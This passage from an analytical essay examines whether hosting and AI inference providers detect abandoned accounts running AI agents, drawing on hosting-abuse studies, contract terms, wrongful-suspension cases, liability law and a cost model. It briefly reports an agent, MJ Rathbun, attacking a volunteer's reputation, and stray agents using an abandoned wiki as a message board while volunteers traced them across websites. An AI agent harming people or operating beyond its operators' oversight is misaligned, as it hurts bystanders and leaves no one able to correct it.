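Nobody seems to have tested whether providers wait for a complaint before acting against an abandoned account. The closest experiment used hacked websites, which should be easier for a hosting provider to notice than a missing owner, because a hacked site does things no honest customer would want.

### Twenty-five days of attacks

For *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*, Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon (2013) rented five accounts from each of 22 shared hosting providers, which run many customers' websites on one server. Twelve of the providers were among the most popular in the world, and ten were regional.

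The researchers signed up under their real names, put a harmless website on each account and then attacked their own sites for 25 days. Each of the five accounts at a host faced a different attack:

- Every hour, a script tricked an online shop into revealing customers' credit card numbers, which the researchers had invented.
- Every hour, a script uploaded a web shell, a program that lets an intruder control a site from a browser, and used it to plant code of the kind that infects visitors' computers.
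- A phishing kit imitated Bank of America's website, and a script typed in a made-up victim's details four times an hour.
- Every hour, a program disguised as part of the operating system tried to contact a chat server, as hijacked computers often did to collect their orders.
- Two well-known malicious files sat in the account, one of them a worm that 36 of 42 antivirus products recognised.

Canali and colleagues first tried the attacks on their own server. Free security tools could block or detect four of the five, and a simple firewall rule would have stopped the disguised program.

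Only one host warned its customer. Seventeen days after the malicious files first appeared, it reported one of them and threatened to suspend the account unless the customer replied within 24 hours. It missed the worm in the same folder, so the warning probably came from an automatic scan that no employee followed up.

Eighteen of the 22 hosts stopped the disguised program completely, half by disabling the function that launched it and half by blocking its connection. But none of them told the customer that something on the account had been trying to reach a chat server every hour for weeks. Blocks like these apply to every account automatically, so a host can prevent some harm without learning which customer has a problem.

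Some hosts also checked new customers carefully. Seven of the twelve global companies asked for photo identification and a copy of the payment card for at least one of the accounts, and several hosts compared the customer's location with the billing details. This fits the idea that hosts look for problems that could lose them money. A stolen card can do that, while a hacked site costs the host very little if its owner keeps paying.

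Lack of incentive may not be the whole explanation. Canali and colleagues also tested six security services that charged up to $30 a month to watch a website for this sort of trouble, and the services did about as badly as the hosts. The best one listed one malicious file on its control panel but didn't email the customer. It also detected an infected page, but only the day after the researchers had reported that page to public blacklists. Customers can't easily tell whether such a service works, so its seller may not have had much reason to look hard either.

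The experiment is more than 13 years old, and hosts may well scan more thoroughly now. The sample was also small. Even if the 22 hosts had been chosen at random, one warning among them would be consistent with up to a fifth of all hosts warning their customers. The researchers also tested whether hosts noticed compromised sites, not absent owners. A host that missed a phishing page on its own server would probably also miss a customer's death, but a host that scans for phishing pages today still has no reason to notice that a customer has died.

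### Real and false complaints

On the 25th day, the researchers began writing to the hosts as if they were ordinary web users, sending up to one complaint a day for five days about the phishing pages and the malicious files. Half of the hosts never replied. (The paper's conclusion puts the share that reacted at only 36%, perhaps because it leaves out reactions that the researchers thought inadequate.)

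Of the eleven hosts that replied, seven answered the same day or the next, while one took 16 days on average. Five suspended an account, and four removed files. One of those four deleted the customer's entire website, including the clean pages.

The team held accounts at three of the global companies. After complaints about its accounts at two of them, all three companies closed all of the team's accounts within a few hours. The same support staff signed the notices, and they had apparently matched the team's personal details. They could presumably have done this earlier, but did so only after somebody complained.

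After receiving a complaint, another host gave the account's owner a few hours to remove the phishing pages or face suspension. The researchers did nothing, as a dead owner would, but the host left the account running and the pages were still online several days later. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing abandonment.

The team then tested whether hosts checked complaints before acting on them. They replaced the sites on two other accounts with a harmless page of news headlines and a picture, and sent complaints to 19 hosts. One complaint said the page offended the writer's religious views, and the other said it looked like a phishing scam.

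Four hosts replied that they had checked the site and found nothing wrong. But one suspended the clean account the same day, another deleted all its pages, and a third forced a password change and disabled the home page and the picture. Two more threatened suspension but never carried it out. Most of the rest ignored the false complaints, which was the right result, though several of them had also ignored the real ones. Only one of the 22 hosts handled both real and false complaints properly and promptly.

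If an outsider complains about an abandoned agent, the provider might therefore close the agent's account, do nothing, or close someone else's account by mistake.

### What hosts monitor

*Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) examines, from the hosts' side, why hosts so seldom fix the security holes that outsiders report to them. In earlier studies, only 20% to 30% of such reports led to a response or a repair. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the researchers interviewed one person at each of 24 companies in eleven countries. Twelve of the companies mainly sold shared hosting, eight sold virtual machines, and four were agencies that build and run websites.

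Most of the companies that owned their equipment monitored network traffic, memory and similar measures, mainly to keep their service running well. If a hacked site didn't disrupt anything or use more than its share of resources, the host often didn't notice. The owner of one small company said that "our infrastructure does not care about phishing". Only a minority of hosts actively checked the security of their customers' sites.

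The same monitoring would overlook the $300-a-month agent, because the small, regular load it puts on its server doesn't change when its operator dies.

The hosts gave low prices as one reason for doing so little. The fee for a cheap hosting plan doesn't cover the time an employee would need to repair a customer's site. One interviewee spoke of a "bajillion" support tickets a day, and another worked in a business unit with about 50 staff and hundreds of thousands of clients. If the unit had 200,000 clients, each employee would be responsible for 4,000, and spending ten minutes on each would take about four months of full-time work.

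The hosts also considered most of these problems the customer's responsibility. Nearly all said they would remove phishing pages or malware once they had evidence of them, but they generally left outdated software alone, partly because some feared legal liability for a site they had altered. A host that considers outdated software the customer's responsibility is unlikely to think it should check whether the customer is alive.

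Several companies did more than they had to. One disabled hacked sites early to save time on the phone with customers later. Another sometimes exceeded its contract to keep customers' goodwill. Three acted out of a sense of duty to the rest of the internet. The owner of one of these, the company whose infrastructure wasn't affected by phishing, said, "We don't want our machines to attack other machines."

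These exceptions are encouraging, but they are fewer than they seem. One of the three companies is a spin-off of another. Stivala and colleagues also describe these hosts as acting without waiting for the customer, so an outsider may still have reported the problem first in some cases. The hosts acted partly because customers were slow to answer, which suggests that some would be willing to disable the site of an owner who had disappeared. But they would do it because the site was causing trouble, and a quiet agent wouldn't be causing any.

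The researchers didn't check what people told them in the interviews, and a company that agrees to talk about security may take it more seriously than most. This makes it more striking that so few claimed to look for abuse. Their accounts also fit well with the experiment, which tested what hosts actually did.

### Who complains, and how hard

Some complaints work much better than others. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) measured how long illegal or fraudulent websites stayed online after somebody first reported or recorded them. They found that this depended most on whether anyone with a strong reason to remove the site was trying to.

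Their clearest comparison involves phishing sites that imitated two brands of the same online company in January 2008. The researchers collected reports from many sources, so they knew about sites the company had missed. The table's first two rows cover only the sites on free web hosting.

| Type of website | Who was pressing for removal | Average time online |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites the company knew about | The company | 4.3 hours |
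| Phishing sites the company had missed | Nobody at the company | 114.7 hours |
| Fake escrow agents, which steal payments they promise to hold safely | Volunteers | 222 hours |
| Sites recruiting people to launder stolen money | Volunteers, as a low priority | 308 hours |
| Illegal online pharmacies | Apparently nobody | 1,371 hours |

The phishing sites the company missed lasted about 27 times as long as the ones it knew about. The free hosts evidently could remove phishing sites quickly and usually did when the company asked.

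Technical difficulty doesn't explain why the pharmacies stayed up so long. They hid behind a constantly changing set of hijacked computers, but phishing sites that used the same trick lasted only 96 hours on average. The severity of the law doesn't explain the differences either. Sites with images of child sexual abuse stayed up for an average of 30 days, although they were illegal almost everywhere. Moore and Clayton attribute this to sending reports through national police forces instead of straight to the host.

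The losses from the money-laundering sites were spread across many banks. None of them pursued the sites, because no bank could be sure that removing one would help it rather than a competitor. An abandoned agent that sends a little unwanted email to a lot of people might keep running for the same reason.

The company may have first found the more conspicuous phishing sites, which other people would also have been more likely to report. Half of the missed sites on free hosting were gone within 29 hours, perhaps because someone else complained or the host found them itself. The data aren't enough to determine how often hosts acted on their own.

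More recent evidence shows how poorly complaints can work for people with less power than a large company. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, followed 70,502 web addresses reported under American copyright law for showing intimate images without consent. Only 4% of the pages were gone from the websites hosting them within 48 hours, and fewer than half were gone after 60 days. Most of the reports came from performers, who had income to protect as well as a personal stake. American law has little force over websites hosted abroad, which may partly explain the low removal rate.

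It is hard to see who would complain about an abandoned agent. The executor probably has the most to gain, since the estate in the earlier example stood to lose $7,200, but may not know the account exists. If the agent harms a stranger, as MJ Rathbun did when it attacked a software volunteer, that person has good reason to complain but no department to pursue the complaint, and may not know which company to write to.

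### Why some hosts have more abuse than others

It would be easy to conclude that hosts with a lot of abuse are the ones that don't care about it. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, tested this idea with about 131,000 phishing domains from 2015, spread across 45,358 hosting providers. Their model predicts the number of phishing domains at a host, λ, from four facts about its business:

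ln λ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

Here x₁ is the number of internet addresses assigned to the host, x₂ is the number of those that carry websites, and x₃ is the number of domains it hosts, all on a logarithmic scale. The last factor, x₄, is the percentage of its domains that share an address with many others, a sign of cheap shared hosting. The β values show how strongly each factor matters.

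The four factors explained 84% of the variation in phishing between hosts, and the first three, which mostly measure size, explained 83% alone. In the fitted model, a host ten times as large on all three measures would have nearly eight times as many phishing domains. A high count therefore mostly means that a host has many customers.

The researchers then compared 105 pairs of very similar hosts on facts that would have been too much work to collect for every host. Hosts that charged more had less phishing, while hosts with more popular websites or more sites built with common software such as WordPress had more. These and a few other factors explained 77% of the remaining variation.

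The work a host puts into security still makes a difference. *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, a study of 1,259 shared hosts by Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), estimated that effort from signs such as up-to-date software. A host that moved from the worst tenth to the best tenth for web application security could expect a quarter as many phishing incidents.

So it would be unfair to judge one host's motives by its abuse count. But the 84% doesn't show that incentives are unimportant, because it describes differences between hosts, which an incentive they all share can't explain. If no host looked for phishing, large hosts would still have more of it than small ones, and size could still explain nearly all the variation, even though searching would reduce phishing at every host.

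Both studies also count how many phishing sites appeared, a number that depends heavily on customers and attackers. Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) argue in *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* that how long abuse stays online is a better guide to a host's attitude. They also observe that hosts typically learn of abuse only when somebody notifies them.

Hosting providers mostly act on problems with established customers only after someone complains. The main exceptions are automatic blocks, steps to protect their own equipment, and a few unusually conscientious companies. None of these would single out an abandoned customer who pays on time and uses a steady amount of computing.

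Most of this evidence comes from shared hosting, where the host controls much of the software. Agents like those described earlier run on virtual machines, where the customer controls most of the software, so the host is likely to know even less about what the agents are doing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic look for

Large inference providers search their customers' activity without waiting for a complaint. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company's threat intelligence team found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases range from a network of fake dating apps to surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's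 answers).

OpenAI does similar work. In June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that OpenAI had banned. One group had produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* mentioned tools that the company builds to detect and investigate such campaigns. It also described an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation around a supposed research institute. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian operation, which used fake journalists and a think tank to spread political messages.

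Outside tips may have started some of these investigations, but neither company waits for a victim to complain before investigating. Both appear willing to lose customers over what they find. The revenue from a propaganda account is probably trivial compared with the damage to OpenAI's reputation if a newspaper found the account first. Anthropic has a more direct interest in stopping distillation, which can help a competitor copy its main product.

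Inference providers are also in a better position to look for problems than hosts. A customer's text has to pass through the provider's systems before the model can answer it, so the provider can check the text for signs of fraud or an attack. A host that rents out a virtual machine mostly sees how heavily the machine is used.

But even a perfect search for harmful use would miss a harmless-looking agent with no operator. When the $300 agent has nothing to do, the messages it exchanges with the model every half hour contain nothing that resembles a scam or a weapon, and they may be identical the day before and the day after its operator dies.

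To find this agent, the provider would have to notice that its operator had stopped sending messages. It might be able to, since an agent's calls often include its recent conversations. But many living operators leave a working agent alone for months, and an agent that handles email constantly receives messages from strangers, which the provider would have to distinguish from those sent by the person responsible for the account. Nothing in the threat reports suggests that either company looks for operators who have gone silent.

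If an abandoned agent began running scams, OpenAI or Anthropic might well catch it. The company would probably ban the account for fraud without learning that the operator was dead. Smaller harms are less likely to attract attention. An attack on one volunteer's reputation, like the one by MJ Rathbun, doesn't clearly fall under any of the seven areas in Anthropic's report.

Providers can also lose track of their own agents. In September 2026, outsiders reported that thousands of stray agents, believed to be OpenAI's, were using an abandoned German wiki as a message board. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, most of which they couldn't link to any company.

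OpenAI and Anthropic act on serious misuse even without a complaint, but an abandoned account would still most probably come to their attention through a complaint or a failed payment. There is much less evidence about smaller inference providers, including those that run freely downloadable models such as Kimi K2.5. A small company that sells model calls cheaply may have no threat intelligence team, and is probably closer to the low-cost hosts that Stivala and colleagues interviewed.

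## What does a provider risk by cutting off a paying customer, and by keeping one?

A provider that cuts off an operator it wrongly suspects has gone for good may face a claim for damages, bad publicity and lost business. If it leaves the account running and the operator's agent harms a stranger, the stranger may blame the provider.

### What the contract allows

Under its customer agreement, last updated in June, AWS (2026) can end any customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It then keeps the customer's data for another 30 days, and the customer can retrieve it after paying any outstanding bills. If AWS wrongly concluded that an operator had died, the operator would therefore have about 60 days to object before losing any data.

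AWS can also suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer poses a security risk, may be committing fraud, has seriously breached the agreement or hasn't paid. It can do the same if the customer has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course" or is going through bankruptcy or dissolution. So AWS can already suspend an account because the company behind it has closed, but nothing in the agreement requires it to check whether a customer is still operating. The clause doesn't mention death, although a freelancer who has died has presumably ceased to operate.

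If the provider isn't sure the customer has gone, the ordinary 30-day notice is safer for everyone. It requires no proof, whereas AWS must have reasonable grounds to believe a company has dissolved before suspending its account for that reason. If AWS then terminates the account on those grounds, it also no longer has to keep the data for 30 days.

Even a customer with a valid complaint would recover little. The agreement excludes compensation for lost profits, the value of the customer's data and the service being unavailable, which is most of what a wrongly suspended customer would want. It caps anything else at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The cap for the $300-a-month agent would be $3,600, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover that. Google Cloud's terms have a similar cap, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies'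 terms.

Courts may not enforce all of this. In September 2025, AWS added wording acknowledging legal limits on how far it can restrict its liability, and many countries give consumers rights that a contract can't remove. A small host's contract may also be less carefully written. Still, a provider that gives the notice its contract requires faces little legal risk.

### Who holds the contract afterwards?

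In most legal systems, a dead person's contracts and debts pass to the estate, so the executor can usually close the account or ask for its data. But AWS customers may not transfer their agreement without the company's consent, or give their login details to anyone except people working for them. An executor who signed in with the dead operator's password might be breaking these rules, and would do better to write to AWS.

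In England, a dissolved company's remaining property, including its contractual rights, generally passes to the Crown, but a court can usually restore the company to the register within six years. If a provider deleted everything on the day of dissolution, the restored company could become its customer again.

Nearly all the risk of cutting off a customer comes from wrongful suspensions. If the operator has gone, probably nobody will sue the provider for stopping the agent. The estate in the earlier example would save $300 a month, and its executor is more likely to ask why the provider kept charging.

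### What wrongful suspensions have cost

The best-documented case began in May 2019, when the hosting provider DigitalOcean locked out Raisup, a two-person AI start-up. According to DigitalOcean, Raisup started ten virtual machines at once and ran their processors at nearly 100%. An automated system wrongly flagged this as cryptocurrency mining, locked the account and switched off the machines. An employee unlocked the account 12 hours later but forgot to mark the heavy use as approved, so the system soon locked it again. A second employee took 29 hours to review the case, then refused to restore the account.

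Raisup's technology chief, Nicolas Beauvais, complained on Twitter. The Register's *DigitalOcean drowned my startup!* (2019) quotes him as saying "We lost everything", including a year of database backups. He said he now had to explain this to Fortune 500 clients. DigitalOcean restored the account within four hours of its final refusal. The backups were intact, but the account had been locked for about 46 of the previous 49 hours, and the machines had lost the contents of their working memory.

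DigitalOcean's system normally spared customers with a good payment history, but Raisup was using credit and didn't have one. Afterwards, the company considered ending automatic shutdowns for accounts more than 90 days old and having two employees review each final refusal. These protections are sensible for living customers, but they would also protect abandoned accounts, because an account that has paid $300 every month for two years looks like a good customer.

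In the second case, described in *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (Seuros, 2025), a consultant who had been paying the account's bill, about $200 a month, really did disappear, though Seuros had a card on file throughout. On 10 July 2025, AWS asked for verification within five days. The form expired, AWS took until 20 July to send another, and on 22 July it rejected Seuros's documents as unreadable. AWS closed the account the next day, and support staff later said they had "terminated" the account's resources.

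Windows Central's *AWS Data Crisis* (2025) quotes AWS as saying that it gave advance warning, followed its standard security rules and did not make a system error. Seuros also repeated a supposed insider's claim that AWS had been running a test on "dormant" and "low-activity" accounts. Seuros couldn't prove this, and AWS's statement contradicts it. If the claim were true, the test would be a rare example of a provider looking for inactive paying customers.

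The data turned out to have survived. In *AWS Restored My Account*, Seuros credits the recovery to an AWS employee who read the first post and took the case to a vice-president. AWS restored the account two days after the employee first wrote. It had only stopped the servers and still had a copy of the database from 19 July, so Seuros lost a few weeks of work instead of ten years.

This quiet account held encryption keys that Seuros needed to restore clients' backups. While AWS had the account locked, water destroyed the server room of a call centre with 60 remote workers, and Seuros couldn't help the company recover its systems. A provider that saw only a little-used account paying $200 a month couldn't have known that clients' backups depended on it.

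The episode's cost to AWS is less clear. Seuros claimed that clients who together spent more than $400,000 a month with AWS, 2,000 times the bill on the closed account, had agreed to leave. Seuros was an angry customer and made the claim before AWS restored the data, and there is no record of how many clients left.

These mistakes also affect very large customers. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway, a hosting company that runs part of its service on Google's machines. Railway (2026) describes an outage of about eight hours that spread to all its customers. Railway has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). The Stack reports that Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google and now plans to use it only as a backup. Google gave no public explanation, and one of Railway's own customers moved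 to Microsoft's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026).

Some customers can't easily leave a provider that cuts them off. Ayer (2025), in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time*, describes Google repeatedly suspending SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites. During the first suspension, Google told Ayer to write from the email address on the account, which Google had disabled. Google lifted the third suspension shortly after Ayer's post reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. SSLMate still needs a Google account because its own customers use Google Cloud.

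At least one such case involved an AI agent. In *WORD OF CAUTION*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying customer complains that Google froze a company's entire account for six days over the way OpenClaw used its Gemini model. The company kept its backups with Google, so it couldn't reach those either. It now wants to depend less on any single provider.

Bad publicity changes providers' policies. After Google cut off a company that monitored hundreds of wind turbines, it announced measures to prevent sudden suspensions (9to5Google, *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*). Railway's experience suggests that these measures didn't fully work. Billing systems can also lock customers out by mistake. MongoDB's *Accounts Locked Out* (2025) explains that a database move accidentally restarted an outdated process, which locked out some customers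 of its database service for more than three hours.

These stories probably make a typical mistake look more damaging than it is, since customers who can't attract attention don't make the news. DigitalOcean also said that most people who appeal a suspension are abusing the service. But some wrongly suspended customers presumably leave without writing about it, and there seem to be no figures on how many.

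None of these providers was looking for abandoned customers, unless the supposed insider at AWS was right. They were mostly trying to stop fraud or abuse, which can require acting within hours. They made their mistakes worse by giving customers no way to reach anyone who could fix them. A provider that suspects the operator of a harmless agent has died can wait for months before acting.

### Cox and the customer who paid $317.63 a month

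The best evidence of what a provider risks by keeping a customer comes from a copyright case. Record companies and music publishers sued Cox, which sells internet access to six million American homes and businesses, because its subscribers had shared songs illegally in 2013 and 2014. The facts below come mainly from the ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024).

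A company working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices. Cox took no action on the first complaint about each subscriber and eventually refused to accept more than 600 notices a day from the record companies' trade association. Its policy allowed thirteen strikes, and it reset the count for subscribers it had terminated and then reinstated. Over the same period, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable-use rules and more than 600,000 for not paying.

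One Cox employee expected a repeat offender to do it again but suggested another chance, noting that the customer "pays 317.63 a month". The music companies' complaint, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume 1 of 2*, quotes the former head of Cox's abuse team as saying "f the dmca!!!" about the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law on online copyright. This is clear evidence of a provider weighing a customer's fees against a reason to cut that customer off. Most providers' internal messages never come out in court, so we can't tell how unusual Cox was.

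In 2019, a jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works under two legal theories and awarded nearly $100,000 for each work, a total of $1 billion. Contributory liability, as courts then understood it, applied to a company that knowingly helped somebody infringe. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have supervised.

In 2024, the Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. It upheld the contributory claim and ordered a new trial on damages. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the contributory claim as well. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will use its service to infringe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*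 (2026). The provider must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

Cox had kept the customers and their fees, and it escaped the $1 billion. But the lawsuit took nearly eight years, so other companies may not be eager to follow its example. Two of the nine justices agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning, warning that internet providers no longer faced a realistic risk of this kind of liability, whatever they knew about their users.

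The ruling leaves much undecided. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that trademark law still has a standard much like the one the Court rejected, under which a supplier can be liable for continuing to serve someone it has reason to know is infringing. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, also expect uncertainty in other areas of intellectual property. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) said the ruling doesn't give immunity to platforms that ignore piracy. The Court also did not address defamation, fraud or negligence, which are at least as likely to arise in cases involving an abandoned agent.

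The ruling may reassure inference providers less than hosts that charge a flat fee. Cox defeated the vicarious claim because its fees were flat, but a provider with metered pricing earns more when an agent copies more. The Fourth Circuit contrasted Cox with a department store that was liable because it took a percentage of every record a trader sold on its premises, including bootlegs. An inference provider looks somewhat like that store, although it would earn just as much if the agent did the same amount of lawful work. Vicarious liability also requires the ability to supervise the customer, and Ochoa notes that most courts accept the power to cut off access as proof of that ability. No court seems to have considered this argument in a case about an abandoned agent.

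### Does looking create liability?

A cautious lawyer might advise a provider not to look for problems, since nobody can blame it for ignoring problems it doesn't know about. This was reasonable advice in the United States in the 1990s. In 1991, a court found that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory publication that it carried but hadn't reviewed. Four years later, another court treated another online service, Prodigy, as the publisher of a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards.

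Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under it, courts can't treat a provider as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else supplied, and they can't hold it liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. The main exceptions include intellectual property and federal criminal law. Looking through an agent's posts and finding an attack like MJ Rathbun's wouldn't normally make a host liable for the attack.

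Section 230 protects inference providers less clearly than hosting providers, because it covers information from "another" source and a victim could argue that the provider's own model helped write the attack. Its protection for removing objectionable material also doesn't obviously cover closing a harmless account because the operator has gone, so a provider would have to rely on its contract to do that.

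In the European Union, three articles of the Digital Services Act deal with the question directly:

- Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal material that it stores for a customer if it doesn't know about it, or removes it promptly after finding out. If someone sues for damages, the host can also lose this protection by ignoring facts that make the illegality obvious.
- Under Article 7, a provider doesn't lose its protection solely because it investigates on its own initiative, as long as it does so carefully and in good faith.
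- Under Article 8, governments can't impose a general duty on providers to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity.

Article 7 lets a host investigate without losing the protection of Article 6, but the host must act on what it finds. It loses that protection if, for example, an employee opens an agent's files, discovers a phishing kit and leaves it running. American copyright law is similar. Ochoa explains that hosts don't have to monitor customers to qualify for protection, but must promptly remove specific infringing material once they know about it. The lawyer's caution is therefore justified only if the provider plans to do nothing about what it learns.

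The advice makes even less sense for abandoned customers. A provider that learns an operator has died, or hasn't signed in for a year, still doesn't know of any illegal activity. If it does find some, no operator is around to object when it switches the agent off. Some of the hosts that Stivala and colleagues interviewed feared liability for altering a customer's website, but a provider can stop an agent without altering it.

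Not checking for abandoned customers can also expose providers to legal costs they may overlook. The AWS agreement requires customers to defend AWS against claims arising from their use of its services and to cover its losses. That promise is worthless if the operator's company has dissolved, and a dead operator's estate can probably pay only until the executor has distributed the money. A stranger harmed by the agent would then have nobody left to sue except the providers. The claim might well fail, but a $10,000 legal bill would still wipe out 100 months of margin on the $300 agent.

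### What a provider may look at

AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except to provide or maintain its services, or to comply with the law, so it would struggle to justify reading an agent's notes for signs that the operator was alive. Sign-in dates and payments are records about the account, not content the customer has stored, so a search limited to them should be much easier to reconcile with the promise. Because these records are also the most useful for noticing an absent operator, privacy is a smaller obstacle here than in a search for scams.

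An inference provider would often have to search the content itself for the operator's messages, which is harder to justify. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a lawful basis for using personal data and limits that use to what is necessary. A company that scans text for fraud can't assume it may use the same text to work out whether somebody has died.

The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, although some member states have their own rules. This is of limited help to a provider, because it has to examine accounts before it knows which operators are dead, and most of the people it checks will be alive.

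Privacy rules also limit what a provider can tell anyone else. The American Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from sharing the contents of stored messages with outsiders without consent or a legal order. A provider might be able to tell an operator's business partner that an account needs attention, but it generally couldn't share what the agent had been writing. According to Seuros, AWS also cited privacy when it refused to move the bill to the card already on file.

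### Notice, pauses and saved copies

A provider risks more by cutting off a quiet account that pays on time than by keeping it. Keeping the account does the provider no harm unless the agent harms somebody, and even then the law protects most hosts until they know about the harm. A mistaken suspension hurts the provider at once, mostly through bad publicity and lost customers. A credible complaint of illegal activity makes keeping the account riskier, particularly in Europe, because a host that does nothing after receiving one may become liable itself.

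A provider can cut off a customer much more safely by doing it in stages. It could start by contacting the operator in several ways, since a single email is easy to miss. Seuros found the request for verification by chance, in Gmail's promotions folder. If nobody replied, the provider could switch the server off for an hour on a working day and see whether anyone complained, which IT departments call a scream test. After that, it could pause the server indefinitely and keep a saved copy.

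At five cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full copy of a 20-gigabyte machine like the ones Shapira and colleagues used would cost $1 a month. An OpenClaw agent could restart from the files in that copy, but it would lose anything held only in working memory, as Raisup did. An inference provider may not need to save anything, since it can refuse the agent's calls until the operator gets in touch.

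Pausing an account can still do damage. Railway rethought its use of Google after eight hours offline, and the call centre needed Seuros's keys during the weeks when they were unavailable. But a living operator who had missed several messages could usually get the agent running again within a day. The provider would then have an annoyed customer, which is much better for it than a blog post about ten years of deleted work.

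## When would searching pay for itself?

Searching pays for itself if a provider gains more from finding abandoned customers than it loses in margin, search costs and damage from its mistakes. Most of these quantities have no published figures, but invented figures can still show which quantities matter most.

### The provider's calculation

Take the earlier provider with 100,000 accounts, each paying $300 a month, and suppose that 100 of the accounts are abandoned. The provider runs an automatic check on every account. An employee follows up each account the check flags, and suspends it if the operator seems to have gone for good. All the values in this table are assumptions:

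| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of accounts that are abandoned | 0.001 |
| s | Share of abandoned accounts the check catches | 0.8 |
| f | False-alarm rate: share of other accounts it flags by mistake | 0.01 |
| m | Monthly margin on an account | $100 |
| v | Monthly margin from reselling the freed capacity | $0 |
| T | Months the abandoned account would have kept paying | 24 |
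| c | Cost of checking one account | $0.05 |
| k | Cost of following up one flag | $5 |
| w | Share of false alarms that end in suspension | 0.05 |
| W | Cost to the provider of each wrongful suspension | $2,000 |
| H | Average harm prevented by stopping an abandoned agent | Unknown |
| a | Share of that harm the provider would have had to pay for | 0 |

The check catches 80 of the 100 abandoned accounts and also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Closing those 80 accounts loses the provider $100 a month each for 24 months, or $192,000. Running the check costs $5,000, and following up all 1,079 flags costs about $5,400. The employees wrongly suspend about 50 customers, which costs another $100,000. The provider ends up about $302,000 worse off, or $3.02 for every account it checked.

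The general formula for the gain per account is:

gain = p·s·[a·H − (m − v)·T] − c − k·[p·s + (1 − p)·f] − (1 − p)·f·w·W

Searching would pay for itself if the harm a provider avoids paying for by catching abandoned accounts exceeded the margin it gives up on them plus the costs of checking, following up and wrongly suspending people.

To break even, the provider would have to avoid paying for an average of about $3,780 of harm per abandoned account caught (a·H in the formula). If computing is so scarce that another customer takes the capacity at the same margin, v equals m and the average falls to about $1,380. Most abandoned agents probably harm nobody. If one in 100 did, that agent would have to cause harm costing the provider $378,000 to reach the $3,780 average.

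Two years is a generous value for T, because it assumes that the provider finds the account as soon as the operator dies. With 12 months left, the loss would be $2.06 per account and the break-even figure about $2,580.

Automated monitoring makes searching more feasible, and Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that it has weakened the economic case for shielding platforms from liability. But even a free search would leave the provider $2.92 worse off per account, because checking and following up come to only about 10 cents of the $3.02.

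Hua and Spier (2024) reach much the same conclusion with a formal model in *Holding Platforms Liable*. In the model, a platform charges firms for access to its users and can pay to detect the harmful firms. It has a reason to do so only if it loses money on each harmful firm it keeps. If the platform owes nothing for the harm and the firms can pay little or nothing for it, the platform spends nothing on detection. Mistakes in detection weaken its incentive further, since blocking a harmless firm also loses revenue.

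### What the calculation leaves out

The $300 a month is a cost to the dead operator's estate and revenue to the provider, so it cancels out for society as a whole. But if the agent is useless to everyone, society loses the $200 a month in electricity, hardware and staff time that the provider spends on serving it.

Closing 80 such accounts two years early would save $384,000 of real costs. The search and its mistakes cost about $110,000, which leaves a gain of $274,000, or $2.74 per account checked. Searching is therefore worthwhile for society even if the agents never harm anybody, but the provider loses $3.02 per account.

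This result is less certain than the provider's loss. The $2,000 covers only what a wrongful suspension costs the provider, and the customer may lose much more. The gain disappears if a wrongful suspension costs everyone combined more than about $7,480 on average, which seems quite possible for a customer whose business depends on the server. Stopping the agent also saves less if some of the $200 pays for hardware that would otherwise sit idle, and more in a shortage, when somebody else wants the machine.

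### One correct flag in 13

Only 80 of the 1,079 flags are right, or about one in 13, even though the check catches most abandoned accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor AI agents, uses the standard formula for this:

share of flags that are right = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

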